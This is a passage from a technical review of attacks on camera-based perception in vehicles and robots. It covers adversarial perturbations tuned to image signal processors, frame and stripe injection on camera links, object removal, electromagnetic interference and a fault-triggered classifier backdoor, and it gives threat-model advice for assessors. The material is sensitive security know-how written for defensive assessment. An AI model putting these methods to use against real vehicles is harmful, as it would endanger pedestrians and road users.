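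In experiments on other systems, attacks also worked better when the attacker planned for the processing. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that locate buttons in screenshots. Its untargeted attack succeeded about 73 to 75 per cent of the time, but less than 21 per cent after mild blurring or JPEG compression that it was not designed for. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that a single preprocessing step made black-box attacks up to seven times less effective, though attackers who knew about the step could do much better.

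Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, tested JPEG compression as a defence for an image classifier. The classifier labelled between 8.5 and 59.1 per cent of the images correctly under eleven ordinary attack settings, but only 0.08 per cent under an attack designed to get through such defences. Ordinary image processing may therefore stop an attacker who copies a perturbation from a digital experiment, but a threat model should not count it as protection against one who has studied the product.

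### Attacking one ISP and sparing another

Early researchers largely assumed that the image signal processor (ISP) would pass an adversarial pattern through unchanged, and some suggested processing steps like noise reduction as a defence. Phan, Mannan and Heide tested these ideas in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) on two commercial ISPs, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71, and two simple software ISPs. They looked for changes to a raw image that would fool a classifier behind one ISP but not the same classifier behind another.

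To calculate such a change, an attacker needs to know how each raw pixel affects the final picture, but cannot get this information from a hardware ISP. Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the ISP, using raw images and the colour pictures the ISP made from them. The imitation looked good but was not accurate enough for the attack. They therefore altered the target images in various ways, ran them through the real ISP and trained the network further on the results.

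They then searched for the perturbation δ that made this sum as small as possible:

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)).

Here x is the raw image, f is the targeted ISP followed by the classifier, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each fᵢ is another ISP followed by the same classifier. L measures how far an output is from the desired one. The first term pushes the classifier's output for the targeted camera towards the wrong label, and the other terms preserve its original outputs for the remaining cameras.

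Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor, captured them with an industrial camera and added the perturbation to the raw images, the same stage at which a device on a CSI-2 link would act. The table gives the results for attacks on the Movidius ISP. The first column of figures shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, and the others show how often it made any mistake when the images went through an ISP that the attack did not target.

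| Attack on the Movidius ISP | Movidius | ARM Mali-C71 | Demosaicing and smoothing | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt to spare the others | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Designed to spare the others | 92.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even in the first row, the pattern failed on the other ISPs in 60 to 72 per cent of cases, so an unfamiliar ISP is an obstacle to someone who cannot experiment with it. But an owner or workshop can experiment on the car itself, and anyone else may be able to buy the same chip.

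The second row matters for accident investigation. Suppose an investigator replays recorded raw frames through a different ISP, perhaps because the laboratory uses its own software. A perturbation made for the vehicle's ISP could have no effect, and the investigator might conclude that nothing was wrong with the images. A replay should use the same ISP model and settings as the vehicle.

Phan and colleagues also displayed the attack pattern on the monitor, so that it had to pass through the lens as well. The attack succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time when their calculation ignored the camera's processing, and up to 95 per cent of the time when they modelled that processing.

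Their experiments used a classifier, which labels a whole picture, rather than a detector. They also computed a new perturbation for each image in 30 steps, with the image already available. An interposer on a live stream has no access to the next frame until it arrives.

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, had already dealt with this problem by computing universal perturbations in advance, as Wu and colleagues also do in their attack on a USB camera. Li and colleagues attacked a system that recognised human actions in 16-frame clips, and the attacker could not tell where each clip began. They designed a repeating sequence that worked from any starting point and caused misclassification rates above 80 per cent for the chosen actions. This part of the attack is simpler against a detector that processes one frame at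 a time, because there are no clip boundaries. Li and colleagues did not work with raw images, so their result does not show that a universal perturbation would survive an ISP as well as Phan and colleagues' individual perturbations did.

### Later work on cameras and raw images

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed people with adversarial patches using two cameras and four phones. A patch from 2019 hid the person from a YOLOv5 detector in 0 to 35 per cent of pictures, depending on the camera. Another from 2023 failed on five of the six cameras. Wei and colleagues then designed a patch while a simulated image signal processor (ISP) adjusted six of its own settings to weaken the patch. The resulting patch succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of pictures on every camera. Each patch was tested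 on only 20 pictures per camera, so one picture changes a success rate by five percentage points. The ISP simulation explains only part of the improvement, because a version of the patch designed without it succeeded in 55 to 85 per cent of pictures.

In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, extra ISP processing did not reduce the attack's success rate, so the tests do not fully support their description of the ISP as a natural defender. The 2019 patch hid 19.7 per cent of people with the original images and between 22.9 and 38.3 per cent under four other ISP settings. Random noise in place of a patch also hid more people under those settings, so the detector itself probably performed worse under them.

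Transfer between cameras hardly matters to an attacker with a device in one known car, but it matters much more to someone who wants to sell the same device for many models.

In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) altered raw images so that the ISP's output looked normal at full size but turned into a different picture when a program shrank it. Like Phan and colleagues, they trained a neural network to imitate the ISP, in this case a software one called OpenISP. The classifier gave all 100 altered images the label of the hidden picture. YOLOv5, an object detector, also reported the hidden object every time. Li and Chen prepared each image separately, so the result shows that such a change can survive both the ISP and resizing, but not that a device could compute it at video speed.

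Smoothing the raw data with an averaging or median filter reduced the attack's success to zero. However, Li and Chen had not designed the attack to withstand filtering, and one that was might still succeed. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) found that most defences against scaling attacks fail when the attacker designs the attack for the resizing, the defence and the model together.

Raw images can also help a defender. Zhang and colleagues' method converts a suspect colour picture back into an estimated raw image, develops it again with two different ISPs and blends the results. Against a strong standard attack with changes of up to 4 levels out of 255, a detector scored an mAP of 60.2 with this defence and 33.5 with JPEG compression. The method assumes that the attacker changed the picture after the camera's own ISP, which fits a compromised host or a camera that sends colour images.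 On a CSI-2 link, the attacker designs the change to survive the camera's ISP, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such a change would also survive the two ISPs in their method.

### Does an interposer need to keep changes small?

The usual limit ε constrains an interposer only if a person or program checks the images. Han and colleagues point out that nobody is expected to watch an autonomous system's camera feed, and that anyone who did would see the change only briefly. Zhang and colleagues' detector results cover pixel changes of up to 4 levels, but an interposer can change a pixel by up to 255. A detector's robustness to small perturbations is therefore weak evidence about its safety on an unprotected link.

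A large change can also be hard to notice. If the attacker replaces a pedestrian with the pavement behind them, thousands of pixels may change by 100 levels or more, but the picture still looks normal. A pattern of ±8 across the whole frame is within the usual limit, but a program that measures noise in a clear sky might find it. On the link, the size of a change therefore matters less than whether it looks plausible to the person or program checking the images.

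An investigator may be able to check for tampering using a recording. If the recorder copies frames before the injection point, comparing them with what the detector received can reveal even a small change. If it copies them afterwards, it stores the false frames, and the attacker only needs them to look right. Lossy compression may also erase a subtle perturbation from the recording. When the investigator runs the detector on that recording, it may find a pedestrian that it originally missed, making the failure look like a passing fault. An image-scaling attack is hard to spot because the recorded frame looks normal at full size. To preserve evidence of both kinds of attack, the vehicle can save the exact resized images that entered the detector in the few seconds around any collision or emergency stop, without lossy compression.

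When the same camera supplies both a driver's screen and the detector, as a reversing camera may, the attacker has another reason to keep changes subtle, because the driver would probably notice a frozen picture or a missing car. But an attacker who tampers with only the detector's feed, after the stream splits, can leave the driver's picture unchanged.

Automatic checks can expose an attack even when no person is involved. Han and colleagues assume that a car can detect an obstructed camera and switch off automated steering. The detector's output can also reveal an attack. Li and colleagues note that a perturbation that changes every result may produce nonsense, such as a crowd of people all performing rare actions. They trained theirs to affect only the chosen actions. A car's software could similarly flag a problem if every object on a busy street vanished at once, so an attacker would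 do better to remove only one.

*ISPCloak* (2026) uses a neural network to convert AI-generated pictures into raw form, to get them past deepfake detectors. An interposer might use a similar technique to make false frames look like genuine camera data, so a check for realistic sensor noise may not catch them.

A threat model should set the limit on an attacker's changes according to the system being assessed. If a vehicle has no recording, display or automatic check of the image, the assessor should assume that any pixel can change by any amount. If it has any of these, the assessor should note where each one gets its copy of the image and which changes it has revealed in tests.

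## Attacks that rewrite frames in transit

An attacker on the link has to deliver a false frame when the computer expects a real one. In published demonstrations, researchers have replaced the whole frame or a band of it with material prepared in advance, added a fixed pattern to every frame, and removed people by pasting in background from earlier frames. The more the change depends on the current frame, the more computing the attacker has to do before the next frame arrives.

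### Replacing the whole picture

The easiest attack is to replace the camera's video with a different one. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that standard CSI-2 neither encrypts nor authenticates image data, so a device between the camera and the host can send fabricated video that the host will treat as coming from its own sensor. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works internally, because an ordinary picture of a stop sign should work on any detector that recognises stop signs.

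On Ethernet, the real camera keeps sending unless someone stops it. *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras*, by the security company PlaxidityX, describes an attack on a live camera stream. Sending a recorded video while the camera was running would only have mixed the two streams and blinded the receiver. The company's researchers therefore worked out how to reproduce the commands that start and stop the camera, so that they could play their recording while the camera was stopped. They had already blinded the receiver more simply, by sending a false end-of-image message after the first few bytes of each image, which made the receiver drop the rest.

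Peri and Wool built a software tool that similarly replaces frames from the live camera in their test car. The tool briefly stops the camera, sends several prepared frames showing a stop sign or a red light, and restarts the camera. Some connection details change with every video stream, so the tool has to intercept the link at least once per stream to learn them.

The tool stops the camera by sending it a command. This fits poorly with the assumption in Peri and Wool's tests of defences that the attacker has no position on the control channel. Both can be true if the attacker can send commands but cannot read or alter those from other devices. An assessor should check separately whether the network allows each of these abilities.

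Peri and Wool ran the tool on the computer connected to the camera, so their experiment assumed that an attacker could first break into another control unit. They used a live link, but an object detector called MobileNetV3 stood in for the car's driving software, so the car did not react. The detector ran on every frame and recognised the false sign.

### Replacing a few rows

GigE Vision sends a frame as a series of numbered packets, each holding four or five rows of pixels. Peri and Wool's tool can send false packets that carry the current frame's number and arrive before the genuine ones. The computer then builds part of the picture from the false packets, which replaces a horizontal stripe without stopping the camera.

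Peri and Wool looked for the smallest stripe in which the detector reliably recognised each object. A stop sign needed 135 of the frame's 1,216 rows and a red light needed 65:

135 / 1216 = 11.1 per cent, and 65 / 1216 = 5.3 per cent.

At about 4.6 rows per packet, the stop sign takes some 30 of the frame's 263 packets and the red light about 15.

A stripe cut from another photograph also contains that photograph's sky and buildings, which may look odd. The tool can avoid this by copying the same rows from the previous frame, pasting only the sign into them and sending the result. Peri and Wool call this patch injection. It uses the same number of false packets but visibly changes much less of the picture. If the sign is as wide as it is tall, it covers 135 × 135 = 18,225 pixels, or 0.8 per cent of the frame. The rest of the stripe is one frame out of date. At 50 km/h and 20 frames per second,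 the car moves 0.7 metres between frames, so distant scenery hardly shifts.

A single false frame is unlikely to stop a car. Peri and Wool use an estimate that the car must detect the sign for 2.58 to 5.25 seconds, or 52 to 105 consecutive frames. In their live demonstration, the tool inserted a sign and the detector recognised it. For a larger comparison of full frames, stripes and patches, they used recordings, including 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from their own drives, and edited the second frame of each pair. Patches were the hardest for their image-based checks to detect.

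A device wired into the camera's data lane does not have to get its data to the receiver before the genuine data, because the genuine data passes through it. Liu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, added sparse strips of light to images passing through such a lane to fool an image classifier. They contrast this with earlier perturbations, which an attacker had to add offline to previously captured pictures. They attacked an edge device, a small computer that runs the neural network close to the camera, rather than a vehicle.

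Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) summarise Liu and colleagues' design in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*. Liu and colleagues used a programmable logic chip on the link of a MIPI camera, and hardware limits restricted them to strips of a single colour. They chose the strips by a black-box local search, which starts with one arrangement, tries small changes and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The attacker has to see the classifier's outputs but not its weights, and could run the search on another unit of the same product.

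Strips suit a device with little computing power. A few numbers describe each strip, so the search for an effective one is much smaller than a search over millions of pixel values. The device also only has to overwrite passing data with a constant, without storing or analysing the picture. However, a bright line across the image is easy to see. The result may also not carry over to object detectors. One strip can change the single label a classifier gives the whole picture, but a detector gives separate answers for many parts of the picture and might still find most of the objects.

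### Adding a computed pattern to every frame

Wu and colleagues attacked a YOLO detector by placing a small computer between a USB camera and the computer running the detector. The device adds a perturbation across the whole of each picture and passes the result on, while appearing to the receiving computer as an ordinary camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, describes the method as intercepting camera data before the operating system processes it. The attacker therefore does not need to run any software on the robot, but does need the detector's weights to compute the perturbation, which makes this a white-box attack.

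To compute the pattern, the attacker first needs a number that measures how strongly the detector is reporting objects. Wu and colleagues use

L = Σ σ(cᵢ) σ(pᵢ),

summed over all the candidate boxes that the network considers. Here cᵢ is the raw confidence that box i contains an object, pᵢ holds its class scores, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Raising L pushes more candidates over the reporting threshold and produces a fabrication attack. Lowering L produces a vanishing attack. A second version of the formula also divides by a term that grows with the size of the boxes, so that raising L makes the boxes smaller. Small boxes overlap less, which should help more of them survive non-maximum suppression.

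The attacker then improves the perturbation δ in small steps, using a standard method called projected gradient descent:

δ ← limit(δ + α · sign(∇L)).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise L. The method ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves every value by the same step α in that direction. It then clips any perturbation outside ±ε to the nearest limit. With ε = 8, for example, a perturbation of +7 that receives a step of +2 ends at +8 instead of +9. For a vanishing attack, the steps go in the opposite direction, to lower L.

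To make the perturbation universal, the attacker cycles through many sample images and updates the same δ on each. Updates from different images can change a pixel in opposite directions, so the pattern may never converge. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply the step size α by 0.98 after every pass, which reduces it to 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 of its original value after 100 passes.

### Measuring whether the attack worked

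Wu and colleagues argue that mean average precision (mAP) is the wrong measure for this kind of attack. mAP is zero both when every real object vanishes and when the detector reports hundreds of false objects and none of its boxes matches a real one, although these failures would make a vehicle behave very differently. When mAP is zero, it also does not distinguish a false dog reported with 99 per cent confidence from one reported with 60 per cent. Because mAP compares the output with hand-drawn boxes, it mixes the effect of the attack with mistakes the detector would have made anyway.

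Fabrication attacks can also add many false boxes without lowering mAP. Suppose a picture contains one pedestrian, whom the detector finds with a confidence of 0.90, and the attack adds 100 false pedestrians at 0.80. Average precision ranks the boxes by confidence, so it reaches full recall at the first box, before counting any false ones, and the picture scores 1.0. A single false pedestrian at 0.95 would halve that score. On a test like this, mAP depends more on whether the false boxes outrank the real one than on how many there are.

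Wu and colleagues propose three replacements:

- Mean confidence variation is the average change in the raw confidence of all candidate boxes.
- The number of boxes is the count that remains after non-maximum suppression.
- Relative box variation is, despite its name, the share of boxes that stay in the same place.

The third measure is the percentage of boxes in one output that also appear in another. The number of shared boxes is the sum of the two outputs' counts minus the count left after merging them and removing duplicates. If the original picture has 10 boxes, the altered one has 8 and the merged set has 12, then 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 boxes are shared, and the measure is 6 / 8 = 75 per cent. While the attacker computes the pattern, a value near 100 per cent between consecutive steps means the pattern has settled. In the final comparison with unaltered pictures, a low value means few of the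 reported boxes were there before.

Raw confidence is easier to interpret on the 0-to-1 scale. A candidate box over empty road might have a raw value of −3, which σ converts to 0.05. If the attack raises the raw value by 4.68, the confidence becomes 0.84, and the box will probably appear in the output. A rise of only 1.36 gives a confidence of 0.16.

### Results on seven simulated maps

Wu and colleagues tested the universal perturbation on video from CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded 30 seconds on each of seven maps at 10 frames per second, with different times of day and weather, and computed the perturbation from the first map only. They compared their method with TOG, an older one that uses YOLO's training loss and a constant step size. The table gives the results after 100 passes with ε = 8. Each pair of figures lists their method first and TOG second.

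| Map | Boxes per frame | Mean confidence variation | Boxes in the same place as without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (used to compute the pattern) | 346.0 / 2.7 | 7.10 / 2.66 | 0.08% / 43.3% |
| 2 | 63.5 / 1.6 | 3.82 / 0.75 | 1.5% / 83.5% |
| 3 | 24.8 / 2.2 | 4.68 / 1.36 | 11.2% / 87.4% |
| 4 | 100.5 / 0.7 | 6.05 / 2.23 | 0.3% / 64.9% |
| 5 | 70.0 / 1.0 | 5.73 / 1.69 | 0.3% / 76.0% |
| 6 | 66.8 / 3.2 | 6.18 / 2.47 | 1.5% / 96.6% |
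| 7 | 35.2 / 0.7 | 4.55 / 1.88 | 1.0% / 76.7% |

The pattern also works on maps it was not computed from, but the effect is much weaker and took many passes to develop. After the first pass, the training map already had 166 boxes per frame, while four of the other six had fewer than seven.

The percentages in the last column use the number of boxes in the altered picture as the denominator, so hundreds of false boxes push them towards zero even if the detector still finds every real object. Two surviving boxes out of 346 would be only 0.6 per cent. On map 3, 11.2 per cent of 24.8 is nearly three boxes per frame, so the detector may still have found many of the real objects. The table is strong evidence of fabrication but gives little evidence about whether a particular pedestrian disappeared.

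The comparison with TOG also changes the loss, the starting point and the step size at once. In separate tests on single images, Wu and colleagues found that shrinking the step made the attack more effective, but they could not identify a best loss. The shrinking step may therefore account for much of the difference. The starting point seems to matter too. TOG starts from random values, and a random start gave a stronger attack than starting from zero in only two of ten runs.

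All these figures come from recorded, simulated video. Wu and colleagues also demonstrated the hardware with a live USB camera, which shows that a small computer in the cable can alter the pictures, but they did not test a vehicle. Hundreds of false boxes would also be an obvious warning sign to any software that checked for them.

Later researchers have applied universal perturbations to newer software, again without a live link. *TrackFlood* (2026) computes a separate pattern for each of three recent detectors, including YOLO26. Because YOLO26 skips non-maximum suppression by default, a flood of boxes cannot slow that step, so *TrackFlood* aims to overload the tracker instead. It computes the patterns from 17 recorded sequences in KITTI, a collection of real driving data, and tests them on four others. The timings come from an embedded computer of a type that robots use, so they are more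 relevant to a deployed system than desktop timings. *TrackFlood* describes a fixed pattern as more realistic for an attacker but generally weaker than one computed for each frame.

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) looks for a single pattern that changes the detector's output on all frames of a clip. It compares the output on each altered frame with the output on the original, rather than with hand-drawn boxes. This avoids the mixing of errors that Wu and colleagues criticise in mAP. It also adds a penalty that favours patterns simple enough to reproduce from a few horizontal and vertical profiles. A check for random-looking noise may miss such a pattern.

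### Can the attacker keep up with the camera?

Wu and colleagues also tried computing a new perturbation for every frame. Consecutive frames look much alike, so they start from the previous frame's perturbation and take a single step. This ran at 12.44 frames per second, which means that each frame took

1 / 12.44 = 0.080 seconds, or 80 milliseconds.

A camera running at 10 frames per second allows 100 milliseconds per frame, which is enough for the calculation and leaves about 20 milliseconds for other work. At 20 frames per second, only 50 milliseconds are available, which is not enough. Wu and colleagues timed the calculation on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a powerful desktop graphics card. A small computer inserted in the cable is far slower, so their measurement does not show that it could finish each frame in time.

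A faster camera is not a reliable defence, however. The method already depends on consecutive frames being similar, so an attacker with enough computing power could use each perturbation for two frames. They could also avoid the calculation by using the universal pattern. For a colour picture of 640 × 480 pixels, the device then adds 921,600 numbers per frame, or about 18 million per second at 20 frames per second, which even a cheap processor can do easily. If the camera compresses its pictures, the device also has to decompress and recompress them, which would probably take longer than the addition and could weaken the pattern.

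### Removing people from the picture

An attacker can hide a pedestrian by covering them with background, without using any perturbation. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, by Hasan, Salek and colleagues at Clemson University, describes an attack that does this at close to video speed. The attacker first runs a detector to find the people in the current frame. For each person, the attack finds the most recent earlier frame in which no detected person overlapped that part of the picture. It copies the background from that frame, pastes it over the person and blends the edges.

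This approach reuses real pixels instead of generating new ones, which saves time and keeps the lighting and texture plausible. But it works only if the camera stays still. In a moving car, the same coordinates show a different part of the world in each frame, so the pasted background would not match. It could still work against a car waiting at a crossing or a camera mounted above a robot's work area, though Hasan and colleagues tested neither.

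They used recordings from a fixed roadside camera at a junction in South Carolina and assumed that the attacker already had access to the roadside computer or the video stream. They took one frame every two seconds from 28 videos, 191 frames in all, and tested each at two resolutions. An attack on a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed every pedestrian in it.

| Detector | Resolution | Fewer detections | Successful frames |
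|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | Both | About 87% | 70.6% to 74.7% |

The attack did worse at the higher resolution partly because YOLO26 detected more people, and the earlier frames did not always clearly show the background behind them. Faster R-CNN, an older type of detector, often reported people who were not there. The attack replaced those regions with nearly identical background, and the detector made the same false detections again.

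The success rates exclude frames in which the detector originally found nobody and frames with no usable background. The published YOLO26 rates fit 154 and 145 successes out of 163 frames, which would mean that Hasan and colleagues excluded 28 frames. These may be the first frames of the 28 videos, which have no earlier frame to copy from. If the excluded frames contained pedestrians, the success rates over all 191 frames would be 81 and 76 per cent. An attacker on a live camera could avoid most of this drop by collecting earlier frames before starting the attack.

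Another limit is that the same model both found the people and judged whether they had disappeared. A real attacker may use a different detector from the victim's and would then fail to remove anyone whom only the victim's detector detects. The attacker can reduce this risk by running a large detector with a low threshold, but this is slower.

On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, the attack took an average of 74 to 172 milliseconds per frame, or about 6 to 13.5 frames per second. With YOLO26, it took 74 to 97 milliseconds, which is just fast enough for a camera running at 10 frames per second but not one at 20. Hasan and colleagues call 100 to 200 milliseconds "near real time" because they take 100 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay for safety messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. They timed the attack on stored frames, so the figures may not apply to a continuous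 stream.

Three publicly available models for detecting edited images performed close to chance at telling the altered pictures from real ones. Averaged over a whole frame, the error for YOLO26 corresponds to about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, but inside the replaced regions it is about 42 levels. The picture as a whole hardly changed because these regions covered only roughly 0.3 per cent of the frame, by the same figures.

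### What the experiments ran on

The table compares the work each attack requires while the camera is running. No vehicle braked or steered in response to false images in any of these tests.

| Attack | Work during the attack | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Peri and Wool, full frame | Stop the camera and send prepared frames | Live camera in a test car, with a detector in place of the driving software |
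| Peri and Wool, stripe or patch | Send prepared rows, or paste a sign into rows from the previous frame | The same live link for the demonstration, edited recordings for the comparison |
| Liu and colleagues, light strips | Overwrite parts of the data with one colour | Live camera link to an edge device |
| Wu and colleagues, universal pattern | One addition per pixel value | Simulated recordings for the figures, live USB camera for the demonstration |
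| Wu and colleagues, new pattern for each frame | 80 ms on a desktop graphics card | Speed on the graphics card, not on the inserted device |
| Hasan and colleagues, object removal | 74 to 172 ms on a data-centre processor | Recordings from a fixed roadside camera |

The attacks shown on live links all need little computing while they run, so prepared frames, stripes and fixed patterns are the more immediate threat. Attacks that respond to each frame are more selective, but so far they need hardware that would be hard to hide in a cable. That obstacle is smaller for an attacker who has compromised a host with a fast processor.

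### Robots, drones and SerDes links

Recent work on robots has moved the injection point into the host. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced a physical robot arm's camera images and joint readings before the security functions of ROS 2 could protect them, so the receiver accepted the false data as authentic. They forged the joint readings continuously while the arm moved, but the forged camera images were only still pictures of the finished task, one for each of two viewpoints. They consider it impractical to forge several live video feeds at once, so their experiment is evidence about faking a task's completion, not about attacking a detector that steers a moving robot.

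*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) cites real-time attacks by Khan and colleagues that insert synthetic frames while a drone transmits its video. The survey also notes that researchers have tested most defences on fixed image collections and in laboratories, which provides little evidence of how well they work on live video.

None of these experiments rewrote frames on a SerDes link. A device in that cable would have to receive and resend an often proprietary format at full speed without disturbing the control signals, which is harder than altering the output of a USB camera. However, an attacker who can open the camera housing or the control unit can avoid the SerDes format by altering the CSI-2 data at either end. The lack of a published attack on a SerDes cable is a reason to assume that one would take more effort and skill, but not that an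 unauthenticated link would detect the change.

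## Attacks that disturb the electrical signal

An attacker can also change pixels without receiving and resending the frame, by adding electrical energy to the data wires, the surrounding field or the camera's power supply. This gives the attacker much less control. With CMOS sensors, the type in most current cameras, published attacks have produced stripes, small blocks and colour shifts rather than pictures the attacker chose.

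### Overpowering the bits on the wires

CSI-2 usually sends each bit over a pair of wires. The receiver reads a 1 if the first wire has the higher voltage and a 0 if the second does. Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, attacked a link where the normal difference was 0.2 volts. Suppose the sensor sends a 0, and a device attached to the wires adds 0.4 volts in the other direction:

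−0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2 volts, which the receiver reads as a 1.

If the sensor sends a 1, the total is 0.6 volts, which is unusually high but still read as a 1. The receiver therefore reads the attacker's bit whichever bit the sensor sends. If the device adds only 0.1 volts, the total for a 0 is −0.1 volts, and the receiver still reads a 0. If the added signal is too strong for the receiver to tolerate, the link fails.

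The timing of the added voltage is harder to control than its strength. The link carried about a billion bits per second, so each bit lasted about a nanosecond, and the voltage had to be right at the instant the receiver sampled the wires. Oyama and colleagues added a simple alternating signal for a short time instead of trying to choose each bit. The signal's timing relative to the image data shifted from row to row. Only some bits changed, which left a small patterned block in the top left corner of the picture.

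They used this block to trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. They added a simulated version of the block to 5 per cent of the training images for a traffic-sign classifier and labelled those images as 120 km/h speed limits. The classifier then read most ordinary signs correctly but usually answered "120 km/h" when the block appeared. The paper's abstract reports 91 per cent clean accuracy and 83 per cent attack success. The results section reverses these figures, and the conclusion gives attack success as 92 per cent. The abstract may have swapped them, since the results section also explains why clean accuracy fell to 83 per cent.

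For this attack, the attacker must first corrupt the training data or replace the model, and then reach the camera link. In simulation, a classifier without the backdoor still labelled 87 per cent of the marked images correctly, compared with 96 per cent of clean ones. Using a model without a backdoor is not complete protection, because the same group's other attack, which Kühr and colleagues rated, did not rely on one.

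By tampering with the link, an attacker can keep the mark in the same place in the picture. When Oyama and colleagues instead printed the marked pictures and photographed them, the position of the mark varied and the attack succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. The device also leaves the picture unchanged until someone activates it. Oyama and colleagues suggest that an attacker could leave it in a shared car and trigger it later by radio. Their version relied on a laboratory oscilloscope for timing, and they tested it on a classifier rather than a detector.

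### Making the receiver lose rows

Cables also act as antennas, so an attacker can disturb a link without touching it. Using a pair of wires, known as differential signalling, is meant to prevent this. Suppose a 1 puts the wires at +0.1 and −0.1 volts, and interference adds 0.5 volts to both. The receiver subtracts one from the other:

0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 volts, which is still a 1.

But if the interference adds 0.2 volts to the first wire and 0.5 to the second, the result is

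0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 volts, which is a 0.

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) measured both wires of a CSI-2 link during an attack and found that the wires picked up different amounts of interference.

The errors make a row's checksum fail. The Raspberry Pi used in the experiments discards such a row and writes the next one in its place. In a Bayer image, rows of blue and green pixels alternate with rows of green and red ones, so after one lost row the ISP reads green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the picture turns purple from that row down. A second lost row restores the order and ends the purple stripe. White, grey and black surfaces keep their colour because their red, green and blue values are equal. The checksum detects the errors correctly, and the stripe results from how the receiver handles the failed row.

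An attacker can choose roughly where the stripes start, how tall they are and how many there are. At 30 frames per second, each frame takes 33 milliseconds, so a burst of interference that starts 10 milliseconds into the frame produces a stripe that starts about 30 per cent of the way down the picture. To time the bursts, Jiang and colleagues detected the start of each frame from the weak field that the data wires give off. Every stripe crosses the full width of the picture, so the attacker cannot recolour one car without also recolouring the car beside it.

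The attack worked on all eight off-the-shelf cameras tested, which included dashboard cameras, a smartphone and three hobby boards. Its maximum range was between 15 and 82 millimetres, depending on the camera, but exceeded 30 centimetres in a test on one hobby board with a directional antenna. Much of the laboratory work used a large amplifier, but the researchers also built a battery-powered device less than 15 centimetres long for under $40. When fixed to the back of a dashboard camera in a vehicle, this device made a detector miss cars and report a person who was not there. The researchers give no success rate for that test.

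In the main experiment, three cameras filmed 100 street scenes on a monitor while the attack added one stripe. The table shows how often each detector's output changed.

| Detector | Any change | An object vanished | A false object appeared | An object changed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
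| Faster R-CNN | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |

These results are for untargeted attacks, which count as successful if any object in the scene vanishes, appears or changes class. A busy street has many objects that a detector only just recognises, so the chance of hiding one particular pedestrian is probably much lower. Jiang and colleagues also tried targeted attacks by simulating stripes on recorded images and searching for effective positions. They hid a chosen truck and made the detector classify a traffic light as a stop sign, but they describe the set-up as ideal. Changes in the camera's exposure altered the colours and sometimes spoiled the effect.

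### Simulating stripes and training against them

*Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) simulates attacks because testing detectors against real interference is slow. Its simulation program deletes chosen rows from a raw image, moves the later rows up, fills the gap at the bottom and reconstructs the colours. Removing m separate rows produces m/2 stripes, rounded up, so five lost rows give three stripes, the last of which runs to the bottom of the picture.

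In a comparison of real and simulated attacks on 100 photographs, the resulting raw images scored about 0.9 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the same as two ordinary pictures of one scene. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the real and simulated attacks in their effect on detectors. These results support using the simulation as a first test, though they do not prove that it is equivalent to a real attack.

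With 1 to 20 stripes at random positions, mAP fell by 19 per cent for YOLOv8 and by 51 per cent for Mask R-CNN and DETR. Some of this loss may come from converting ordinary colour images back into raw ones, which by itself typically lowers performance by 5 to 20 per cent.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues then trained three detectors further on 700 images and tested them on 300 others. The table shows mAP out of 100, where a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the ground-truth box is at least 0.75.

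| Detector | Clean pictures, original model | Striped pictures, original model | Striped pictures, after more training on clean ones | Striped pictures, after training on striped ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 47 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| DETR | 33 | 16 | 14 | 24 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39 | 18 | 21 | 22 |

The paper's headline figure is a recovery of "up to 91%", but this is the share of its clean score that YOLOX kept. It already kept 78 per cent before the training, which therefore recovered about 60 per cent of the loss:

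(43 − 37) / (47 − 37) = 0.6.

Training Faster R-CNN on striped pictures was barely better than giving it extra training on clean ones. The results also do not show whether retraining made the detectors worse on clean pictures. Such training may help a detector cope with brief interference, but it does not restore the missing image data and may not help against a different pattern.

### Patterns that form before the image is digital

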